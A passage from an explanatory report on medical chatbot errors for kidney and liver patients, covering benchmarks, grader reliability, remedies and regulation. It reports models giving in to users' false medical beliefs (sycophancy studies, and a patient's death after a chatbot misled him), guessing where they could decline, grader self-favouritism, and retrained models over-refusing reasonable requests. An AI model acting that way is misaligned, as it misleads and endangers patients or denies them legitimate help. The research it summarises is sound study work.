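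The score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the answer's weighted recommendations that were appropriate, which was 66 ÷ (66 + 8), or 89%. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the answer included, which was 66 ÷ 66, or 100%. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Version of the answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Counts as a severe error? |
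|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rate cutting protein as moderate harm | 89% | 100% | 94% | No |
| All three experts rate it as severe harm | 73% | 100% | 85% | Yes |
| Moderate harm, and the answer leaves out urgent care | 84% | 64% | 72% | Yes |

If two experts chose 1 and the third chose 2, the first row would apply, so a one-point difference in one expert's rating decides whether the answer counts as severe. Leaving out the advice on urgent care counts against the answer much more than the bad advice about protein. That seems right, because bleeding or an infection could kill the patient long before a lack of protein would.

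Suppose physicians had written HealthBench criteria that awarded 50 points for the good advice and deducted 8 for telling the patient to restrict protein. The answer would score 42 out of 50, or 84%. If none of them had thought to include the deduction, it would score 100%. Draelos's physicians rated answers more coarsely, and one who knew the current guidelines would probably have marked this answer unsafe.

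### How an average hides one dangerous item

An answer can have a high average score despite containing a harmful error, because six good pieces of advice can outweigh one bad one. The man's answer scores 84%, well above the best models on HealthBench Professional, and its NOHARM score is 94% if the experts consider the harm moderate. But the late snack it recommends does nothing to undo a delay in treating an infection. Similarly, Qwen's average score on encephalopathy didn't show that it had advised restricting protein.

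Averaging scores over many answers also hides the dangerous ones. If a chatbot gives 95 excellent answers and five that could kill a patient, its average score is high and would barely change if those five were only mediocre. Weighting severe errors more heavily helps a little, but it is better to report the share of answers with a severe error separately, as Wu and colleagues do.

Researchers can also look at a model's worst answer to each question. They ask each question several times, keep only the lowest score, and average these scores across questions. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the best models' average HealthBench scores had doubled within a year, but that their scores were a third lower when measured this way. The worst answer matters because a chatbot has many users. If each answer to a question has a 5% chance of being dangerous, independently of the others,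 the chance that at least one of 16 people gets a dangerous answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

### Counting what an answer leaves out

Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM. *IatroBench* (2026), a test designed to measure omissions, found a similar pattern. It scores the harm from what an answer says separately from the harm from what it leaves out, and a higher score means more harm. All six models had higher average scores for omissions. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for harmful statements and 1.13 for omissions, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.60 and 2.28.

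These results depend on the length of the list of required items. With a list of 42 possible actions per case, even a careful reply will miss some. Many of the omissions in NOHARM concerned counselling and follow-up, and the researchers admit that their automatic grader was very strict. It often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it.

Doctors lose points in the same way. In an experiment, Wu and colleagues asked 101 American generalist physicians to each write plans for six of the cases. The physicians did better with access to GPT-5.4 than with only conventional resources, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Part of that gap may exist because doctors don't write down everything they would tell a patient. A doctor who always tells patients in person to come back if they get worse may leave that out of a written plan, and the grader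 would count it as a potentially harmful omission.

Whether an omission matters also depends on who reads the answer. A liver specialist doesn't need a reminder that new confusion is an emergency, but the man in the example might. A list written for doctors can therefore miss the omissions most dangerous to patients.

Long answers have an advantage in any test of this kind because they have more chances to mention the right things. OpenAI now corrects for this by deducting about 3 points from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points for shorter answers. Wu's team tried a similar penalty, which hardly changed the models' ranking. Neither correction measures whether a patient would find the one urgent sentence in a long reply.

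### How far expert raters agree

In NOHARM, the three physicians agreed on 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. Ratings counted as agreement if they were no more than two points apart, so ratings of 7, 8 and 9 would qualify, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The figure is good evidence that specialists agree on what a doctor should do, but much weaker evidence that they agree on how harmful an error would be.

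Clinicians seem to agree less on safety than on other qualities of an answer. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, clinicians rated answers that health workers had written with and without an LLM. Fleiss' kappa was 0.44 to 0.50 for safety and higher for the other qualities. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The paper suggests that clinicians differ in how much risk they tolerate and how much cautious wording they expect.

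A kappa of 0.44 can go with a high rate of raw agreement. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 answers, each flags ten as unsafe, and they agree on 90. Of the 15 answers that at least one doctor flagged, both flagged only five. If each had flagged ten answers at random, they would still have agreed on 82, because each would have left most answers unflagged. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved: (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.44.

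The same arithmetic applies to Liu's cirrhosis study, where reviewers disagreed on almost as many answers as they flagged for harm. High agreement also doesn't prove that the raters are right, as Fouad's survey of doctors showed for protein restriction.

### When another model does the grading

Physicians are too slow and expensive to grade every new model. Draelos's team collected its answers in late 2024, and the companies had updated the chatbots by the time the physicians finished. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) instead describes a panel of models that made 99,715 judgements on 2,849 answers, about 35 for each.

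Models can grade answers well if experts have already made the difficult judgements. In NOHARM, the grading model only had to decide whether an answer contained each action on the physicians' list. Its agreement with physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 among physicians, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. These figures measure how well the model identifies those actions, not how well it judges harm, which the physicians had already rated.

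Models do much worse when each has to choose a score itself. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study by Nasser in which different models' absolute scores agreed hardly better than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.04), though each model was consistent with itself. For example, one model might give an answer 6 out of 10 every time, while another always gives it 9. Averaging over a panel reduces the effect of any one model's scoring habits, but it can't remove a mistake that all the models share. If their training text is full of old advice to restrict protein, a whole panel could approve the man's answer.

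Another worry is that models may favour their own work. In *IatroBench*, a Claude Opus model did the main scoring, and Opus also had the lowest score for harmful omissions, 0.79. It may have deserved that score, but it would be reasonable to want another grader to check it. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade rival Claude models on HealthBench Professional. Wu's team tested for favouritism in NOHARM by changing graders, and Claude and Gemini also gave OpenAI's models the highest scores. This is reassuring about NOHARM, but favouritism could still affect tests that give the grader more freedom.

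OpenAI also uses automatic monitors on real conversations. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health responses with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. The company doesn't give the starting rate, so the fall could be from 10% to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%. A monitor for factual errors would probably also miss a true answer that leaves out something vital.

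For the same announcement, OpenAI had a panel of physicians compare GPT-5.5 Instant's answers with answers other physicians wrote without AI. The panel rated the model's answers higher and found that they missed fewer warning signs. This is better evidence than an automatic score because physicians judged the answers and compared them with those of other physicians, although OpenAI was testing its own product.

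### Does potential harm predict injuries?

A fair objection is that none of these grades has been checked against what happens to patients. Wu and colleagues say that their harm rates are not rates of real clinical events. Hospitals have known for decades that most errors injure nobody. In a 1995 study of American hospital wards, Bates and colleagues found 530 medication errors, only five of which led to an injury.

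Large headline numbers are unreliable because an unsafe answer doesn't always cause harm. Draelos and colleagues estimate that if chatbots receive 43 million questions a month and 5% of the answers are unsafe, patients receive over 2 million unsafe answers a month. If those answers caused harm as often as the errors in Bates's study, they would injure about 20,000 people a month. The share of unsafe answers that cause harm could be higher at home, because hospital wards have nurses and pharmacists who catch mistakes. It could also be far lower, because many people read an answer and do nothing. Nobody knows which, and the injury estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

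The grades may also fail to predict which chatbot is more dangerous. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical tests nor simulated patients predicted how well people would do with a chatbot's help. This supports the sceptic's point that test scores are a poor guide to real use, but it is not reassuring about safety, because real users did worse than the scores suggested.

The usual argument for judging errors by their potential harm is that waiting for injuries would take too long. If a chatbot's advice seriously injured one in 10,000 kidney patients who used it, researchers would have to follow about 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. They would also have to link the injury to the chatbot, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model. Safety bodies already act on potential harm. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump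 AI chatbots* reports that the patient safety organisation ECRI ranked the medical use of chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, citing wrong diagnoses and recommendations that could be dangerous.

The reply is a convincing reason to fix an error when the fix is simple. No one needs to count deaths before correcting a chatbot that recommends salt substitutes to dialysis patients, because the effect of potassium on the heart is well understood and a warning has almost no downside. The reply is less convincing when the fix has drawbacks. Blocking all dietary questions from kidney patients would prevent every error in the meal plans, but it would also deprive people who never see a dietitian of good advice. To decide whether that would be worthwhile, researchers would need to know how many patients follow the advice, how often somebody catches a mistake in time, and how many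 of the rest are injured.

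## Why do models make these errors, and what reduces them?

Chatbot errors have several causes, and a remedy for one usually does little for the others. Giving a model the current guideline is a well-supported fix for outdated advice, but it doesn't help if the model applies the guideline to the wrong patient. Most of the evidence comes from other diseases or from exam-style questions, so the claim that these remedies would work as well for people with kidney or liver failure is largely an inference.

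| Cause | Remedy | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old advice in the training text | Retrieval from a current guideline | Treatment questions about hepatitis B |
| Nutrient values from memory and faulty sums | Food databases and calculators | Searches of a food database |
| Missing facts about the patient | Follow-up questions and connected records | A trial of symptom questions |
| Random variation between answers | Fixed dosing rules and repeated questions | Hospital prescribing and dietitian exam questions |
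| Agreement with a user's false belief | Better instructions and extra training | Experiments with drug names and diagnoses |
| Guessing | Training models to decline | General knowledge questions |

### Outdated advice and retrieval

A model's training text ends at some date and includes advice that guidelines have since dropped. Retrieval supplies newer text when someone asks a question. Software first splits a guideline into passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then turns the question into a list of numbers in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the model's input.

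The clearest test of this remedy concerns hepatitis B, a viral infection that can lead to cirrhosis. The World Health Organization published a new treatment guideline on 29 March 2024. Five days later, Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues began asking GPT-4 about five invented patients for whom the old and new guidelines differed (*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM-Based Treatment Recommendations*, 2025). GPT-4 could not have learned the new guideline in training. One patient was a 36-year-old man with raised liver enzymes and 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood. The 2024 guideline lowered the threshold for treating such a patient from the 20,000 units set in 2015 to 2,000.

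GPT-4 answered each question first without the 2024 guideline and then with the full text attached. Seven physicians judged whether each answer agreed with that guideline. Agreement rose from 51% (18 of 35 judgements) to 91% (32 of 35) when the guideline was attached. Without it, GPT-4 mostly followed the 2015 guideline.

The 51% is oddly high for cases designed to make the old answer wrong. One reason may be that the guidelines overlap. For example, the drug entecavir is acceptable under both for a patient with weak kidneys and osteoporosis. The physicians also agreed only moderately with one another. GPT-4 always gave its second answer in the same session as the first, so the first could have influenced the second. Even so, an improvement this large is good evidence that GPT-4 lacked the right text and could use it when it was provided.

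Old text is a plausible but less certain explanation for Qwen's advice to restrict protein in hepatic encephalopathy. Nobody has traced the mistake to particular training documents. Liu's team also switched on web search where a chatbot offered it, and the web still contains plenty of old advice about protein. An open web search may return those pages, which retrieval from a chosen guideline avoids.

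Gençer, Ağagündüz and Bingöl (2025) ran the closest test for kidney diets in *Accuracy of Current Large Language Models and The Retrieval Augmented Generation Model*. They asked GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and a model with retrieval 12 questions based on the 2020 KDOQI guideline. The questions covered energy, protein, sodium, potassium and phosphorus for patients on dialysis and for patients in stages 3 to 5 who were not on dialysis. Nutrition experts rated the answers on a five-point scale. Kairat and colleagues point out that the test did not cover whole meal plans or their nutrient content. It is also a weak test of outdated advice, because the guideline had been public for years and was probably in the models' training text.

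Retrieval has also improved chatbot advice on diets for preventing heart disease. *Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement* (Parameswaran, Bernard and colleagues) compared a Llama 3 model with retrieval to ordinary models. The model with retrieval scored higher on every measure of quality except readability and gave no harmful answers, while the ordinary models gave some. Its answers used more technical language, which is a drawback for patients who have to follow them when cooking.

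Retrieval can still find the wrong passage. Suppose a dialysis patient asks, "I have stage 5 kidney disease, how much protein should I eat?" The closest match in the KDOQI guideline may well be the passage about stages 3 to 5 without dialysis. The chatbot would then quote the guideline accurately but recommend about half the protein the patient needs.

Patients can try a simple version of retrieval themselves. In *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice*, an article from Duke University, Spivey suggests uploading an article about treatment guidelines and asking specific questions about it, instead of asking the chatbot for its own advice. The choice of document matters, though, because KDIGO's summary for patients turns its protein target into an upper limit, and a chatbot that followed the summary faithfully would do the same.

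### Wrong nutrient values and faulty sums

A chatbot that gives a potassium total from memory can have the wrong value for a food or add up the right values incorrectly. A calculator fixes only the addition errors. In the haemodialysis meal-plan test, most mineral totals were wrong, but the totals alone don't show which kind of error was more common. Adding up the figures a plan gives for each food would help to tell them apart. If the sum matches the plan's incorrect total, the food values are wrong.

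Models seem to be good at looking values up. Požarnik Vavken, Ogrinc and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems*, connected four models to a food composition database and had each one turn ordinary questions into search filters. For example, a request for fish with less than 200 mg of phosphorus per 100 grams becomes one filter for the type of food and another for phosphorus, and the database compares the values. The researchers report high accuracy at this step, but searching is easier than planning a day's meals within six limits.

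A database also needs a precise description of the food. In American data, a baked potato with its skin contains about 535 mg of potassium per 100 grams, compared with about 330 mg for one boiled without its skin. A 200-gram portion would count as 1,070 or 660 mg. If the plan lists only "potato", the software has to assume how it was prepared, and calculating the total correctly won't fix a wrong assumption.

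Once the foods and portions are clear, ordinary software can add up the nutrients without error and reject any plan that exceeds a limit. Repeated rejections could also show that a request is unrealistic. The 62-year-old man in the meal-plan test had a protein goal and a phosphorus limit that were hard to meet together, so a program would keep rejecting normal menus for him, which is more useful than producing a menu with a made-up total.

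Calculators would help with drug doses in the same limited way. A unit check would have caught the tenfold error in Claude's hourly meropenem dose, but not GLM-4.7's error of putting an old creatinine result into the right formula.

### Missing facts about the patient

For kidney and liver patients, a missing fact may matter more than a wrong one. For example, the protein target for a patient with kidney failure depends on whether they are on dialysis, which a chatbot could find out by asking a single question.

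Real conversations often lack such facts. Spivey reports that Monica Agrawal, a computer scientist at Duke, and her team analysed 11,000 health conversations with chatbots, containing about 25,000 user messages. Some users asked what dose of a drug to take for a condition they might not have. Agrawal is particularly concerned about answers that are technically correct but unsuitable for the person asking.

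The best evidence that follow-up questions help is the randomized study of Fitbit users, in which chatbots that asked them diagnosed symptoms more accurately. Questions would very likely help with diets too, since the right diet depends on a few facts about the patient. But the chatbot has to ask the right questions. It should ask someone with cirrhosis about ascites, confusion and recent weight changes, because a general question such as "Do you have any dietary restrictions?" might get only the answer "low salt".

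Connected records could supply facts that the patient doesn't know or forgets to mention. OpenAI lets American users of Health in ChatGPT connect Apple Health and records from supported hospital systems, One Medical and Function Health. ChatGPT can then use medicines, lab results and recent visits in any conversation, though by default it asks permission first. If a patient declines because they are only asking for a soup recipe, ChatGPT will answer without using their potassium result.

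OpenAI says that physicians tested the product extensively before release and that it trains its models to ask for missing context. Its announcement includes no results for patients with kidney or liver failure. OpenAI also says its strongest health model is for paying users, so a free user with the same records gets a weaker one.

Records could also introduce new errors. A GFR of 9 doesn't show whether someone is on dialysis, and the dialysis clinic may keep its notes in a different system from the hospital. For a patient with ascites, the latest weight in the record includes the fluid, so a protein target based on it would be too high. A potassium result from three weeks ago is a poor guide to today's level. These are predictions based on how the records work, and a test with real patients' records could check them fairly easily.

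### Random variation between answers

A chatbot picks each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different doses. Developers can reduce the randomness, but in Yeh's test of chatbots on kidney-protecting drugs, answers still differed between runs at the lowest setting.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency when the model reasons step by step each time. *Accuracy and Consistency of LLMs in the Registered Dietitian Exam* (2024) found that it improved accuracy and consistency for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Those models are now old, and exam questions have a short list of possible answers.

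Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one. If a model gave the right dose 60% of the time and the same wrong dose the other 40%, the majority of five answers would be right 68% of the time. If it gave the right dose only 30% of the time, the majority would be right 16% of the time, so voting would make things worse. This is a practical problem, as GPT-5.6-terra shows. It was highly consistent but right on only about half of Kousar's painkiller questions.

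Repeating a question can still reveal that a chatbot's answers are unreliable. If it gives 400 mg, 1,200 mg and 4,000 mg for the same patient, nobody should use any of the three. Averaging them would be especially unwise, because none of the answers supported the resulting dose.

For common drugs, it's safer to take the dose from a fixed table and use the model only to find the patient's details and explain the result. Hospitals have used software like this for decades. In a 2001 study at a Boston hospital, Chertow and colleagues alternated periods with and without computer advice on doses for patients with weak kidneys. The advice raised the share of appropriate prescriptions from 30% to 51%, which still left almost half inappropriate.

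A fixed rule gives the same wrong answer every time if the input is wrong. The kidneys remove gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain and seizures. Its American label lists 200 to 700 mg a day for a creatinine clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min, and 400 to 1,400 mg for 30 to 59. The 80-year-old woman whose two kidney estimates fell on either side of 30 could get twice the dose if the software uses the higher estimate instead of the lower. Fixed rules also don't cover the sickest patients, such as a child with liver failure on high-flow dialysis, because no standard dosing table exists for them.

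### Agreement with a user's false belief

Models often agree with a user's mistaken belief even when they have the information to correct it, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. The usual explanation is that developers train models to give answers people rate highly, and people like to hear that they are right. Several experiments fit that explanation, although most measure the behaviour without testing its cause.

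Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked models for false information about drugs that have two names. A typical request would assume that acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. The models could match the names almost perfectly in a separate test. Yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each complied with all 50 requests, Llama3-8B complied with 47, and Llama3-70B refused fewer than half.

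Adding two sentences to the instructions made a big difference. When told that they could refuse and should first recall what they knew about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. Extra training on 300 examples raised GPT-4o-mini's refusals of false requests about cancer drugs from 12% to 100%, although the examples included no cancer drugs.

The retrained GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the retrained Llama3-8B with 12 of 20, so Chen and colleagues seem generous in concluding that the training didn't make the models refuse too much. If a chatbot refused a quarter of dialysis patients' reasonable questions, they would soon switch to one that didn't.

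More recent models still sometimes give in when a patient insists on a wrong diagnosis. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases written as a patient's own account. A simulated patient then insisted on a diagnosis for three more turns without adding new symptoms. On average, the models switched to the patient's wrong diagnosis 23.2% of the time.

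| Model | Adopted a wrong diagnosis close to the right one | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.7% | 2.8% |
| Average of all nine models | 32.1% | Not given |

The two commercial models did much better than Gemma-3-27B, which adopted the invented disease in half of the conversations. But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations where the patient raised a close alternative, mostly to something the patient hadn't suggested. The models also often changed their answers when the patient expressed mild doubt without suggesting another diagnosis. A patient who asks "Are you sure?" about a correct protein target could therefore lead the model to abandon it.

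Some of these switches may have done no harm. Many of the cases were hard enough that strong models often get them wrong at first, so a patient's wrong diagnosis sometimes replaced another wrong one. Medical training and larger model size both helped. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, changed its diagnosis in 48.3% of the conversations about close alternatives, compared with 79.2% for Gemma.

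The paper also recounts the death of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. In 2025, a chatbot falsely convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his recommended treatment would make it worse. His son got opinions from two doctors who had written a study the chatbot cited, and both contradicted the chatbot. Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late.

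The timing of a false claim affects how often models accept it. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five models whose weights anyone can download, using 500 medical questions. The models endorsed a false claim 2.53% of the time when it was part of the first question, but abandoned a correct answer 6.99% of the time when users challenged it.

These rates are far lower than those in the other two experiments, probably because the tasks differed. Ping's questions had settled answers, whereas a diagnosis can be uncertain and Chen's models were instructed to write something false. No single figure therefore describes how often models are sycophantic. In Ping's results, the choice of question affected the rate more than the choice of model did.

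Retrieval helped less when the user challenged the model's answer. Ping's team imitated retrieval by putting the verified answer in the model's instructions. This cut endorsement of false claims in a first question from 3.73% to 1.34%, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% when the user challenged the answer afterwards. The second comparison may understate the benefit because it included only trials in which the model's first answer was correct. The verified answer probably helped the model get more of the difficult questions right at first, so more of them were included.

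Users who claimed to be physicians had 2.62 times ordinary users' odds of talking a model out of a correct answer. This is worrying for hepatic encephalopathy, because most doctors in the Egyptian survey favoured restricting protein. If one of them challenged a chatbot's correct advice against restricting it, the chatbot might well give way to the doctor, whose advice carries the most weight with the patient. No experiment here tested this.

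Real patients rarely argue as persistently as the simulated ones, but their questions often contain a mistake. *MedRedFlag* (2026) collected more than 1,100 questions from a Reddit forum, all with false assumptions that clinicians had corrected before giving advice. Models often answered the questions as asked. For example, "Which low-protein foods are best for my husband's cirrhosis?" is based on the false assumption that cirrhosis calls for a low-protein diet, so a list of foods would be the wrong answer.

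Developers can also change a model's internal calculations as it writes, a method called steering. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026), steering made small models about as resistant to false claims about patient records as models many times their size. The test used only ten records, and even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally accepted a false claim. Patients can't steer a model, but they can leave the conclusion out of their question and ask "What should I eat?" instead of "Should I stop eating meat?" This precaution is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

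### Guessing instead of declining

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on health, law, business and other subjects. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). The rate ranges from 0% for a model that always admits when it doesn't know to nearly 100% for one that never does.

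In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it didn't get right, although it ranked second for the number of correct answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Around the end of October, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5.

The rate is easy to misread, because a model that can answer more questions correctly has fewer chances to guess. The firm's net score is roughly the percentage of answers that were right minus the percentage that were wrong, so both percentages can be estimated from the score and the rate. Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Opus's net score of 48 implies about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus therefore answered more questions correctly but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

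Carbon's pattern looks safer for a dialysis patient who asks how much phosphorus a sausage contains. After an "I don't know", the patient turns to a dietitian or a database, but after a wrong answer, the patient adds the wrong number to the day's total. In an emergency, a refusal could be worse than a decent guess. These results cover general knowledge, so they don't show how often any of these models would invent a drug dose for someone with kidney failure.

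These errors probably arise partly from how developers score models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a refusal, a model will score higher on average by guessing than by refusing. Under the net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold should be much higher for a question about a potassium limit, where a mistake could be fatal.

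Developers can reduce guessing. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was higher, at 59%, but Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October, so this figure may not be comparable with GPT-6 Astra's.

### Do dietitians, pharmacists and doctors catch the errors?

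Clinicians catch some errors but miss many that look plausible and are hard to check by reading. Reviewers in Kazakhstan and in the haemodialysis test overlooked badly wrong amounts in kidney meal plans.

A wrong suggestion can also make a doctor's judgement worse. In a randomized trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians advice from ChatGPT on a set of cases. For one group, the advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy was about 73%, compared with 85% for the group with error-free advice. All the physicians had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the advice.

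Pharmacists have a better record, at least at catching doctors' mistakes. When a pharmacist joined the ward rounds of an American intensive care unit, preventable injuries from prescribing fell by 66% (Leape et al., 1999). The pharmacist knew the patients and could question a dose before anyone gave it. Someone who receives only a chatbot's printout would probably catch fewer errors, since many dosing errors can't be spotted without knowing the patient's kidney function.

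The evidence for dietitians is mostly indirect. Liu's reviewers, one of whom was a dietitian, had the protein target in front of them when they marked the cirrhosis advice. Other checkers should probably decide on the target before reading the chatbot's answer. For a meal plan, the checker also needs to add up the nutrients with software, because nobody can spot an extra 300 mg of phosphorus by reading a menu.

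If 5% of a chatbot's answers contain a harmful error and a reviewer catches four out of five of them, the rate falls to 1%. But a reviewer won't catch a mistake that they would make too, and many doctors would make the same mistake as the chatbot about protein in hepatic encephalopathy.

Most consumers get no such check, because the answer goes straight to their phone. Spivey reports that Agrawal advises people to look at the sources a chatbot cites, but recognises that many lack the time or inclination. Dialysis patients have regular blood tests, which can reveal a potassium problem that went unnoticed in their diet. In the United States these tests are typically monthly, so they may come too late to catch an error that can kill in days.

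### How US and EU rules treat consumer chatbots

American and European rules on medical devices depend heavily on what a company says its product is for, and much less on what patients use it for. An app sold as a potassium planner for dialysis patients would probably count as a medical device, while a general chatbot could give the same patient the same plan and fall outside the rules.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the reasons for its recommendations. That exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. Another exemption covers products for general healthy living, but only if they are unrelated to disease, so an app for planning a kidney diet wouldn't qualify. In January 2026, the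 FDA loosened its guidance on both kinds of software.

OpenAI describes Health in ChatGPT as supporting medical care, not replacing it, which helps keep the product outside medical device rules. That description is harder to defend once the product reads someone's potassium results and medicines and suggests what to eat, though lawyers could reasonably argue either side.

Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026) explains that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, doesn't cover consumer health apps. HIPAA requires a hospital to protect a creatinine result, but it generally stops applying when the patient moves the result to ChatGPT. The patient then relies mainly on OpenAI's promises, such as not to use connected records to train its models or target advertising, and on consumer protection law if the company breaks them. HIPAA coverage would not make the advice more accurate.

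Some states have added narrower rules. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using titles or wording, such as "dietitian," that falsely suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The law doesn't cover errors in the advice itself, such as recommending the wrong amount of protein.

The EU's device rules also start from the maker's stated purpose. Software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside body to assess it before sale. In 2017, the EU's top court ruled that prescribing software can be a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect excessive doses or dangerous drug combinations. A kidney-dosing tool sold for that purpose would closely fit this description. A general chatbot can do the same task, but its maker doesn't sell it for that purpose.

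Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Its stricter rules for AI in medical devices that need outside assessment take effect later. Neither set of rules sets a standard for a general chatbot's dietary advice.

Liability law may matter more to an injured patient. A new EU directive treats software as a product and holds its maker responsible for injuries from defects, even without proof of negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A wrong protein target might not count as a software defect, because courts have treated bad information differently from bad products. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021, the EU's top court ruled that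 the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product under the old directive.
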